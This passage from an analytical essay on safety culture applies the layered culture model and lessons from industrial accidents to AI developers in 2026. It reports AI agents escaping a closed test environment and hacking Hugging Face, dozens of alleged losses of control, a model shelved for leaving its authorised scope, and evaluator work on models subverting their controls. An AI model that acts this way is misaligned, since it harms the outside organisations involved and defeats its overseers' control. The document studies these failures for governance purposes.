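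Another objection is that the reasoning can be circular, as Guldenmund warned. An assessor who infers from the vibrating pumps that operators value coping over stopping, and then uses that value to explain the pumps, has only renamed the operators' behaviour. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) propose keeping culture, in the sense of meanings, norms and beliefs, separate from behaviour and social structure. Researchers could then ask whether people with different beliefs have different injury rates when their work and their bosses are alike. In principle, this answers the objection if researchers can measure the beliefs without relying on the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

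Reiman and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Does the concept of safety culture help or hinder systems thinking*, argue that researchers never properly integrated safety culture with engineering principles. They say people came to see safety culture as a view of the whole system, although its models still start from people and organisations. They found neither theory nor evidence to justify that belief. An assessor using such a model could spend weeks studying operators' attitudes towards a valve without checking whether the valve is suitable.

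Defenders of culture can reply that beliefs influence designs. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, and all three of its reactors shut down safely. When its owner, Tohoku Electric, planned the plant in the 1960s, historical evidence suggested that tsunamis there averaged about three metres. The company built it 14.8 metres above sea level, and the 2011 tsunami reached 14.3 metres. Reiman and Rollenhagen treat this as a success for safety culture and credit a vice president, Yanosuke Hirai, who was adamant about safety.

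Onagawa is a better example than most because it includes a plausible explanation of how a belief affected the outcome. But one determined executive's belief isn't a shared assumption, and the plant survived the tsunami by only half a metre. Researchers also chose Onagawa knowing that it had survived.

### What could the deepest layer add?

Onagawa also shows why a cause can be useless in a forecast. Hirai's caution may well have saved the plant, but by 2010 its effect was already reflected in the plant's height above the sea, which an engineer could measure. Anyone comparing Japanese plants that year would have learned far more from their heights than from the beliefs of the people who chose them.

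The same applies whenever beliefs affect accidents only through behaviour and physical conditions. An assessor who knew both perfectly would learn nothing more about accident risk from the beliefs. Nobody does, so knowing the beliefs might still help where the records lack information. The invented plant has an empty stoppage log, and its pumps have never caught fire. A forecaster with only those records would probably rate it as ordinary. An assessor who knew that operators see stopping as incompetence could predict how they would respond to an unfamiliar alarm.

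Beliefs also affect what gets recorded. If operators don't regard a vibration as a problem, they won't log it, so the plant with the most vibrations may record the fewest. Beliefs may also help forecast change. Two plants with identical records might respond differently to a budget cut if people at one assume that inspections can wait.

Assessors' ratings of the basic assumptions add more to a forecast from records when the two overlap less. Suppose the forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with next year's precursors, the smaller events that may lead to disasters, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.3. If the ratings and the forecast are uncorrelated, using both raises the share of variance explained from 25% to 34%. If they correlate at 0.5, because they mostly reflect the same habits, the share rises only to about 25.3%. The ratings would still predict precursors, but the company would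 gain almost nothing by paying for them.

### A test that could settle it

*Safety as a social effect* (2008) sets two conditions for a causal claim about organisations and accidents. The claim must identify a mechanism by which the organisation's features change behaviour, and it must show differences in accident rates between comparable workplaces. A study of the core could meet both conditions.

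1. Researchers recruit many sites that do similar work, before anyone knows which will have trouble.
2. Two teams of assessors visit each site separately, without seeing its incident records. Each team writes down the basic assumptions it infers, what it expects people to do because of them, and how dangerous it thinks they are.
3. A third party seals these documents. The sites' managers don't see them, because acting on them would change the result.
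4. Other analysts forecast each site's precursors from records alone, using past incidents, overdue inspections, staffing, overtime and any existing surveys.
5. For two years, researchers count precursors that they chose in advance. Instruments should detect as many of these as possible, since staff may not report what they take for granted.
6. The researchers open the documents and check whether adding the assessors' ratings makes the forecasts more accurate, preferably at sites they did not use to work out the formula.

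The second team is used to check whether assessors agree. The written expectations are also needed, because ratings could predict accidents merely by reflecting how untidy a site is. If the assessors are right about the core of a site's culture, the site's operators should also behave as predicted when an unfamiliar alarm goes off.

Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between the ratings and precursors after accounting for the records, researchers would need about 85 sites if the correlation were 0.3 and about 195 if it were 0.2. If two teams each spent a month at every site, 195 sites would take 390 team-months, or more than 32 years for one team. Assessors would also be ethically obliged to report any immediate danger they found, so the researchers should decide beforehand how to treat those sites.

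Assessors would also need a common vocabulary to compare one site's assumptions with another's. Cooper suggests replacing assumptions with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, conformity and achievement, and comparing places with good and bad safety records. That would make scoring much easier, but people can usually state their values, so the researchers might end up testing the middle layer again.

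Even a clear success would show only that assumptions help to predict precursors. To show that assumptions cause precursors, researchers would have to change the assumptions at some sites and not at others. Steijn (2024) notes that companies run many programmes to improve safety culture, but that little is known about whether they work.

None of the studies described here carried out the sealed test. A 2007 study by Teemu Reiman collected some of the data it needs, covering culture at three nuclear sites and their incident rates over several years. According to Cooper, Reiman chose not to analyse whether the sites' values were related to those rates. Three sites would have been too few in any case.

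The nearest attempt comes from Cooper. In his 2016 review, he recommended the "cultural web" as a much better tool than surveys for anyone using the layered model. It covers what a company does about safety, how well that works, how people justify it and what they assume. *Criterion-related validity of the cultural web when assessing safety culture* (Cooper, Collins and colleagues, 2019) reported that the method was highly reliable and that its results agreed with injury records. That is encouraging for assessments that go beyond a questionnaire, but it isn't evidence about the core alone, because the web mixes assumptions with artefacts, and the artefacts may explain the agreement with injury records.

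## What can be inferred about safety culture at AI developers?

Outsiders can say a good deal about what AI companies promised and did in 2026, but very little about what their staff take for granted. While Guldenmund could visit work sites and interview employees at the Dutch service company, anyone studying an AI company from outside has to rely on announcements, incident reports, news stories, a lawsuit and the accounts of people who left. These sources are enough to propose some assumptions that staff may share, but most of the tests depend on events in 2027.

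Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and less of it concerns Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both are frontier AI developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their cultures became a public issue after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Stated values

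OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down frontier development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk agreed with him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Google and Meta then all promised the White House that they would police themselves. Since Amodei and Huang both committed their companies to this accord despite their disagreement, it is weak evidence about the culture of either company.

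OpenAI's more specific statements are more useful. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which they wrote were not meant to stop people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Seat belt laws came long after people had started driving, so the comparison suggests that a company can make a technology safe while the public is already using it. OpenAI states this idea openly and calls it "iterative deployment", which counts against treating it as a basic assumption.

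OpenAI also says it values openness. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The same article reports that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's stated values therefore conflict with its visible behaviour, which is another layer of the model. Much of the delay may predate the framework, however, so an assessor should compare the delays before and after 16 September.

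### What the companies did

Several companies gave up time or money for safety in 2026, which is harder to fake than a statement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and announced a broader pause in September. That month it also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

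Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

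Each of these actions has at least two plausible explanations.

| What the company did | A favourable explanation | A less favourable one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training | Managers accept delays when they see a danger | Managers act mainly after incidents and under outside pressure |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Managers put a bad test result ahead of the release schedule | Managers feared being sued over another incident |
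| Anthropic dropped its pause pledge | Managers wanted the policy to match what they would really do | Managers cared more about keeping up with competitors |
| Anthropic reported its own failures | Staff can admit mistakes and managers listen | Managers expected the failures to come out anyway |

The shelved release is probably the best sign of caution at OpenAI, because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model. The pauses came after things had gone wrong, which fits the "reactive" level of the Hearts and Minds ladder. Anthropic's August pause came only six months after the company weakened its promise to pause. Someone who judged the company by its policy alone might not have expected this, although pausing some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing development.

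OpenAI's decisions after the Hugging Face attack can also be explained in both ways. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers at first had two days on site, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. By comparison, Guldenmund and his colleague kept their diary at the Dutch steel company for three months. Six days might be enough to reconstruct an attack, but it is very little time to learn why managers had accepted the conditions that made it possible.

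### What staff think

Safety climate researchers would send a questionnaire to everyone working at AI developers, but the public hears from staff mostly when they resign, lose their jobs or argue on social media.

The most detailed account came from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he argued that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care, and that its method of strengthening safeguards as problems emerge had become too dangerous (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). He traced this to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which he thought came naturally to people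 who had succeeded through extreme confidence (Mint, *'No place to grow artificial minds'*).

OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring, so that it could catch problems earlier in training. It also said it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. OpenAI had done both, which answers part of Robinson's criticism. But he was objecting to a culture that waits for problems before acting, and pausing after an incident is consistent with such a culture.

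Robinson's explanation is close to Schein's account of how assumptions form. If a company keeps releasing products, fixing the faults and growing, its staff will learn to assume that faults can be fixed, which could be true of many small problems but false of a large one.

However, OpenAI staff dispute this belief in public, so it belongs with the espoused beliefs. In reactions to the essay quoted by the blogger thezvi, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", meaning that AI hadn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. His colleague roon defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". There may be an assumption underneath the belief, such as that the company will always get a chance to correct a mistake, but roon's reply is some evidence against even that. He wrote that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further,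 people would have learned this through iterative deployment.

Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. This may be the most useful claim in the essay because, unlike a broken culture, an outsider could check it by looking at employees' careers. He may have missed some people, and a company could hire such experts and then ignore them. thezvi adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic and Google don't hire them either. If so, the lack of such experts can't explain why one company has more incidents than another.

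There is less evidence about attitudes at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September with a public warning about AI. thezvi thinks, based on his own conversations, that the company works hard at its safety culture and that this shows among its technical staff. But he has also heard the view at Anthropic that the company will muddle through because it is better at operations than its rivals. If both impressions are accurate, Anthropic may have at least two subcultures, but a few conversations reported by one outspoken blogger aren't enough to tell how many people belong to each.

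OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn for what it called policy violations involving sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Colleagues who don't know the details could easily conclude that talking to outsiders is risky, so the dismissals could weaken what Reason calls the reporting culture even if they were justified.

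### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's allegations, which no court has tested. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries by answering subpoenas mostly with public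 information and redacted messages. It wants a court to order changes to the company's testing and impose financial penalties.

Pusateri answered that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and had strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

That defence weakens Bonta's explanation more than his legal case, since OpenAI could still be responsible for what happened. If all the leading companies lose control of their agents at similar rates, something particular to OpenAI's culture can't be the reason, just as tolerance of deviations couldn't explain why Texas City exploded rather than another BP refinery. The figure of 80 doesn't show whether OpenAI's rate is unusual, because nobody has published the number of tests behind it or comparable counts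 for other companies. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, so he may be able to make such a comparison himself.

Like the accident inquiries, Bonta infers a culture from a bad outcome, but he is also trying to win a case, which the Columbia and Baker panels were not. He claims that OpenAI misled consumers and created a public nuisance, and he could win on both claims without showing what anyone at the company took for granted.

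The lawsuit may still bring out internal documents, which could be better evidence about culture than anything now public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in an environment with exploitable flaws. If e-mails show that engineers warned about the flaws and managers went ahead to meet a deadline, the decision was a trade-off and can be explained without a hidden belief. If nobody raised the subject, staff may have assumed that models could not get out of a test environment. Records of how staff discussed other tests, including ones where nothing went wrong, would also help.

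### One inference, worked through

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced the terms on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would send people to work inside OpenAI.

The terms gave these assessors much less access than an employee has. Apollo's team of six may hold substantive conversations only with staff on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.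 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

At least five assumptions could explain this gap between an espoused value and an artefact.

| Possible assumption at OpenAI | What fits it already | What would support it later |
|---|---|---|
| Anything staff tell outsiders may end up in court | California had served a subpoena two months earlier | OpenAI allows free conversation about matters no lawsuit touches, and relaxes the other limits once the lawsuits end |
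| Outsiders may carry secrets to rivals | OpenAI can withhold intellectual property | Assessors can talk freely to staff who know no trade secrets, even about embarrassing incidents |
| A new arrangement should start small and grow | OpenAI calls this a first phase | The approved list grows on schedule, without public pressure |
| Safety is a property of the models, so assessors need data more than conversations | Assessors get models, code and training data, but not Slack | OpenAI grants most requests for data but sees little point in interviews, even on harmless subjects |
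| The company should decide what outsiders learn about it | OpenAI approves assessors and chooses whom they meet | Refusals and redactions concentrate on unflattering subjects |

The gap may also exist simply because Altman promised too much. Korbak called his promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Chief executives sometimes promise things before asking whether their staff can deliver them. If that happened here, the gap is better evidence about Altman than about OpenAI's culture, and we would expect his colleagues to scale back his other pledges too when they have to carry them out.

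All these explanations lead to restricted access in November, so the restrictions can't show which is right. Some details help a little, and they most directly support the idea of a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader one in early 2027, and OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has also agreed to more openness than it did in the summer. When METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier arrangement in July and August, they could publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

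There is also some evidence that the assessments were not a planned first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He quotes Mikita Balesni, another of the researchers OpenAI fired, who had asked colleagues why outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access after that pledge and got no good answer. If OpenAI had planned all along to start small, somebody might have said so, though the people he asked may not have known.

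CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's protocols address that worry with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. But protecting product secrets is a poor reason to limit conversations about, say, who decided to go ahead with a test. If OpenAI restricts those conversations too, the reason is more likely to be legal caution or a wish for control.

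Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Legal caution would explain this unusual rule particularly well, because a casual remark by an engineer could become evidence against the company, but a press office would want the rule too. However, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which suggests that whoever negotiated the terms was not trying to hide everything.

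Another of the terms would conflict with a wish to control what outsiders learn. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, although it can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. An assessor would need to check whether OpenAI gives those reasons more often when the information is embarrassing.

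The idea that safety is a property of the models is the closest to what Schein calls a basic assumption, because nobody at OpenAI would need to decide on it. Engineers who think of safety as something they measure in a model would naturally offer model data, and might be puzzled that anyone wanted to read their messages. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment instead covers misbehaviour by models in one large training run. That scope fits this explanation, but it fits the others as well.

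By December the arrangement was in dispute. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke of Apollo complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer, that talks were continuing and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Because the five assumptions differ mainly over which requests OpenAI would refuse, the dispute is poor evidence for any of them.

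Transluce will provide better evidence, because it has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Suppose OpenAI approves nine of ten requests for data but only two of ten requests to speak to particular employees. A general wish for secrecy would then be a less likely explanation, but the refusals could still come from legal caution or from a belief that safety is a property of models. To distinguish between these, an assessor could ask to interview staff about something with no legal risk, such as how they choose which safety tests to run. A cautious lawyer should have little objection, but a manager who believes safety is a property of models would still see no point in the interviews.

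A result is stronger evidence for one explanation if it would be surprising under the other. Suppose an assessor thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be starting small or trying to control what outsiders learn. She estimates a 60% chance that OpenAI will let assessors speak to any willing employee by mid-2027 if it is starting small, and a 10% chance if it wants control. If OpenAI does so, the probability that it was starting small rises from 50% to about 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If OpenAI only hands over a few more models, which she thought 80% likely if it was starting small and 60% likely if it wanted control, the probability rises to just 57%. She should write these estimates down before she sees the results.

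OpenAI can also be compared with Anthropic, which made the same kind of pledge first. If Anthropic's evaluators end up with similar restrictions, the cause is probably something both companies face, such as pressure from lawyers and competitors. If Anthropic lets its evaluators speak to whomever they like, secrecy and legal risk become weaker excuses for OpenAI, unless OpenAI's legal risk is much greater.

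### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the workforce. Suppose ten people leave a company of 2,000 and publicly criticise its safety culture. They may have been the only ones worried, or 1,000 people may have been worried, with the other 990 staying to keep their salaries or because they thought they could do more good there. Robinson said he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. Staff who remain are also a selected group, since people who find a company's attitude to risk alarming are less likely to join it. Deepwater Horizon's reviewers missed a great deal, but they could report what share of the crew thought colleagues feared reprisals. The public record contains no such figure for OpenAI or Anthropic.

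Critics outside the companies have their own reasons for speaking. An attorney general sues because he thinks a company has done wrong, and Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Companies are no more neutral about themselves. These motives affect which facts reach the public, though they don't make what either side reports false.

Disclosure also makes open companies look worse, much as under-reported injuries can make a badly run depot look safer than a well-run one. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of the facts that critics now use against them. There is much less here about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which might mean that their models misbehaved less, that nobody checked, or that the companies didn't disclose what they found. Ranking the five companies' cultures by the number of embarrassing stories about them would therefore be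 a mistake.

The embedded assessors won't fill this gap, because they are studying models and the systems that monitor them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, including whether training encourages models to subvert their controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Transluce is reviewing tests of behaviour such as deception, METR is looking for misbehaviour that existing tests missed, and Goodfire is analysing the models' internal workings. According to thezvi, none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may notice a good deal about OpenAI's culture while working there, but Apollo, at least, will find it hard to publish anything it learns only from conversation.

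These projects, the lawsuit and the report on the Hugging Face attack are not independent assessments of safety culture at a frontier AI developer. It is uncertain whether anyone had published such an assessment by December 2026.

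## Which lessons carry over to AI developers?

AI developers can probably borrow older industries' methods for uncovering bad news. The methods those industries use to prove that a machine is safe are much harder to transfer, and no industry has a culture score proven to predict disasters.

### The case for borrowing

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the gradual drift towards disaster that Vaughan described at NASA, however capable their models become. They examine the Challenger disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019.

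At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control room's indicators seemed to contradict one another. Operators had long dealt with odd readings without reporting them, because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis. When several appeared at once, they misunderstood what the reactor was doing.

Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down to compensate. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

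Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in these accidents and think all four also operate in AI. Much of their evidence has another plausible explanation.

| Mechanism | In an older case | At AI developers, on their account | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Before Challenger, a contractor's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | People who want caution have to win over people who want speed | Tests may have found little danger |
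| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Each launch without a disaster justifies the next | A safe launch is some evidence about similar models |
| Structural secrecy, in which information gets stuck between departments | Warnings at Three Mile Island never reached people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on launches | Managers may hear the concerns and disagree |
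| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's staff helped to certify Boeing's aircraft | Developers write and enforce their own safety policies | The industry is so new that there was little oversight to erode |

The last row has the best support, because anyone can read the policies and see who wrote them. The third row depends heavily on the accounts of people who resigned in protest. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also say they chose accidents for the quality of the records, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

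A review of 33 studies found the same organisational dynamics in all five industries it covered, including oil, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies have them too. But dynamics this common can't predict which company will have an accident, just as the tolerance of deviations across BP's refineries couldn't predict which refinery would have one.

Barkett and colleagues propose telling drift from learning by looking at when companies revise their safety policies. They expect a company that is learning to revise them after it discovers something about safety, and one that is drifting to loosen them after a competitor makes a move. But competitors make moves often. If rivals release important models at random, averaging one every three weeks, about 76% of policy changes will fall within 30 days after a release by chance. Researchers would have to show that loosening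 follows releases more often than that.

AI developers have loosened some of their written safety commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared successive versions of two companies' policies. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind changed a statement that its safety arguments "will be updated" to one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither company clearly explained the changes. Anthropic did better by giving extensive reasons when it dropped its pledge to pause, but Schein would count published reasons as espoused beliefs, which are sometimes rationalisations.

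Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on research into "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology, such as nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, with few accidents. These organisations study near misses, let anyone halt operations, and treat a period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Managers who think this way would be alarmed by the invented chemical plant's empty stoppage log. However, this research has the opposite selection problem to accident inquiries, because researchers picked successful organisations and listed what they had in common without showing that less reliable ones lacked it.

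Dietterich also applied the lesson to AI's users. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police to find 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms. A police force could handle that if staff had time to check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed would not have that time. So a developer with an excellent safety culture may still sell a product to an organisation that can't use it safely.

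### What an industry body can do

Companies can learn these habits together. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from voluntary safety schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that such schemes can play an important part in AI too, because the schemes use companies' own expertise. They address recommendations to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

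The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American plant operators set up after Three Mile Island. It accredits operators, sends people from other plants to inspect them, and pools incident data. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections also affect what plants pay the industry's mutual insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for insuring AI in a similar way, credits this arrangement with a much better safety culture and a sharp fall in serious incidents.

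INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the fall in incidents after 1979, but the fall alone doesn't show how much. Federal regulators were also checking the plants, and there was no comparison group of American plants without INPO.

It may also be hard to reproduce. Operators had a strong reason to worry about one another's plants, because a second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share a reputation in the same way. That is partly true, but American electric utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A developer that reports a near miss to its peers therefore reveals a weakness to its rivals. Pooling reports through a body that removes companies' names would help, although with so few developers, people might guess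 who was involved.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In most dangerous trades, routine reinforces safety habits. A scaffolder clips on a harness every morning and has probably seen somebody fall. Staff at AI developers have little daily experience to remind them of the worst risks, which are rare, mostly lie in the future, and would largely affect people outside the company. Everyone at a refinery knows that petrol burns, but AI staff disagree about what the worst risks are.

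This objection was stronger before 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both had models break into other organisations' systems, so their staff have real containment failures to study. But those failures didn't hurt the engineers who ran the tests, and practice at containing today's models may not prepare anyone to contain a much more capable one.

Feedback is also slower in AI research. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a forum post based on about ten hours of reading, describes a hospital programme that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years. The writer found the figure hard to believe. Even if it is right, hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks and usually discover mistakes quickly, which is less true of AI research. The writer still expected tracking failures and auditing current practice to carry over, but was less sure about letting the most knowledgeable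 person decide, since someone very good at designing models may be bad at imagining how they could go wrong.

Engineering methods face a more basic obstacle. A 2026 forum post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do more or less any intellectual work. Its writer's former colleagues built an instrument for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what it had to measure and under what conditions, and could predict their test results in detail. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Yet the writer believes something equally rigorous is essential, because developers will not get a second attempt after such systems first have a chance to take power irreversibly.

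In the replies, one reader suggested specifying only the outcomes to avoid, and another suggested first making AI very reliable at narrow tasks. The writer told the second reader that a car may work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. This is also a good objection to trying to prove a powerful AI safe by testing it in a laboratory.

That objection is much weaker when applied to reporting habits, since an engineer doesn't need a full specification of a model to report that somebody switched off its monitor. The post itself lists near-miss analysis among the things that good engineering depends on, and so does MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), whose author comes from refining and chemicals. Outside audits fall in between. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes aviation and medical research as useful models for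 them, but notes that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the old lessons apply to AI despite its newness, but they worry that companies will learn them badly. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Following Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that managers can install. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect when the dissent isn't sincere or colleagues see it as an exercise. Critics also need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Kroll and colleagues add that it matters whether the company has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive,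 so that the critic doesn't have to win the same argument each time.

In the layered model's terms, a company that appoints a powerless critic has added an artefact without changing its assumptions. It may even have made them worse. If engineers have to tick forty boxes that make sense only for a reactor, they will learn to tick without reading, and they may do the same with one that matters. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, another forum post, asks AI companies whether their employees would really follow new safety processes or only claim to, which a company can't learn from its own policy documents.

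### What rules and ratings can see

Regulators have nevertheless started to ask about culture. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a "healthy risk culture". Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A framework is an artefact that consists mostly of espoused values. If a company also supplied anonymous staff survey results, the office would learn something about the company's safety climate, but it would need fieldwork like Guldenmund's to learn what staff take for granted.

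Ratings of companies have similar limits. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria concerned culture. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

| Criterion | Examples of high scores | What earned them | Layer |
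|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Anthropic, Amazon, G42 and xAI (50%) | Statements that the company takes the risks seriously | Espoused values |
| Risk culture | Nvidia (75%) | Promises to interview engineers about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills | Espoused values, until someone checks that the drills happen |
| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42 (90%) | Anonymous channels for reporting breaches of the policy | Artefacts, if the channels exist |

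Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on the second criterion. xAI scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI, which is very different from asking them whether they dare to delay a launch.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. xAI, for instance, promised to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Scoring also required judgement. One researcher scored the governance criteria, which included culture, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team discussed disagreements until few remained, so their final agreement doesn't show that people scoring independently would give the same scores. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

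These ratings are useful for holding companies to their word. Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a specific promise has some legal force. The ratings would be a poor way to identify the company with the safest culture, because careful drafting alone could quickly raise a company's score.

### An assessment a developer could commission

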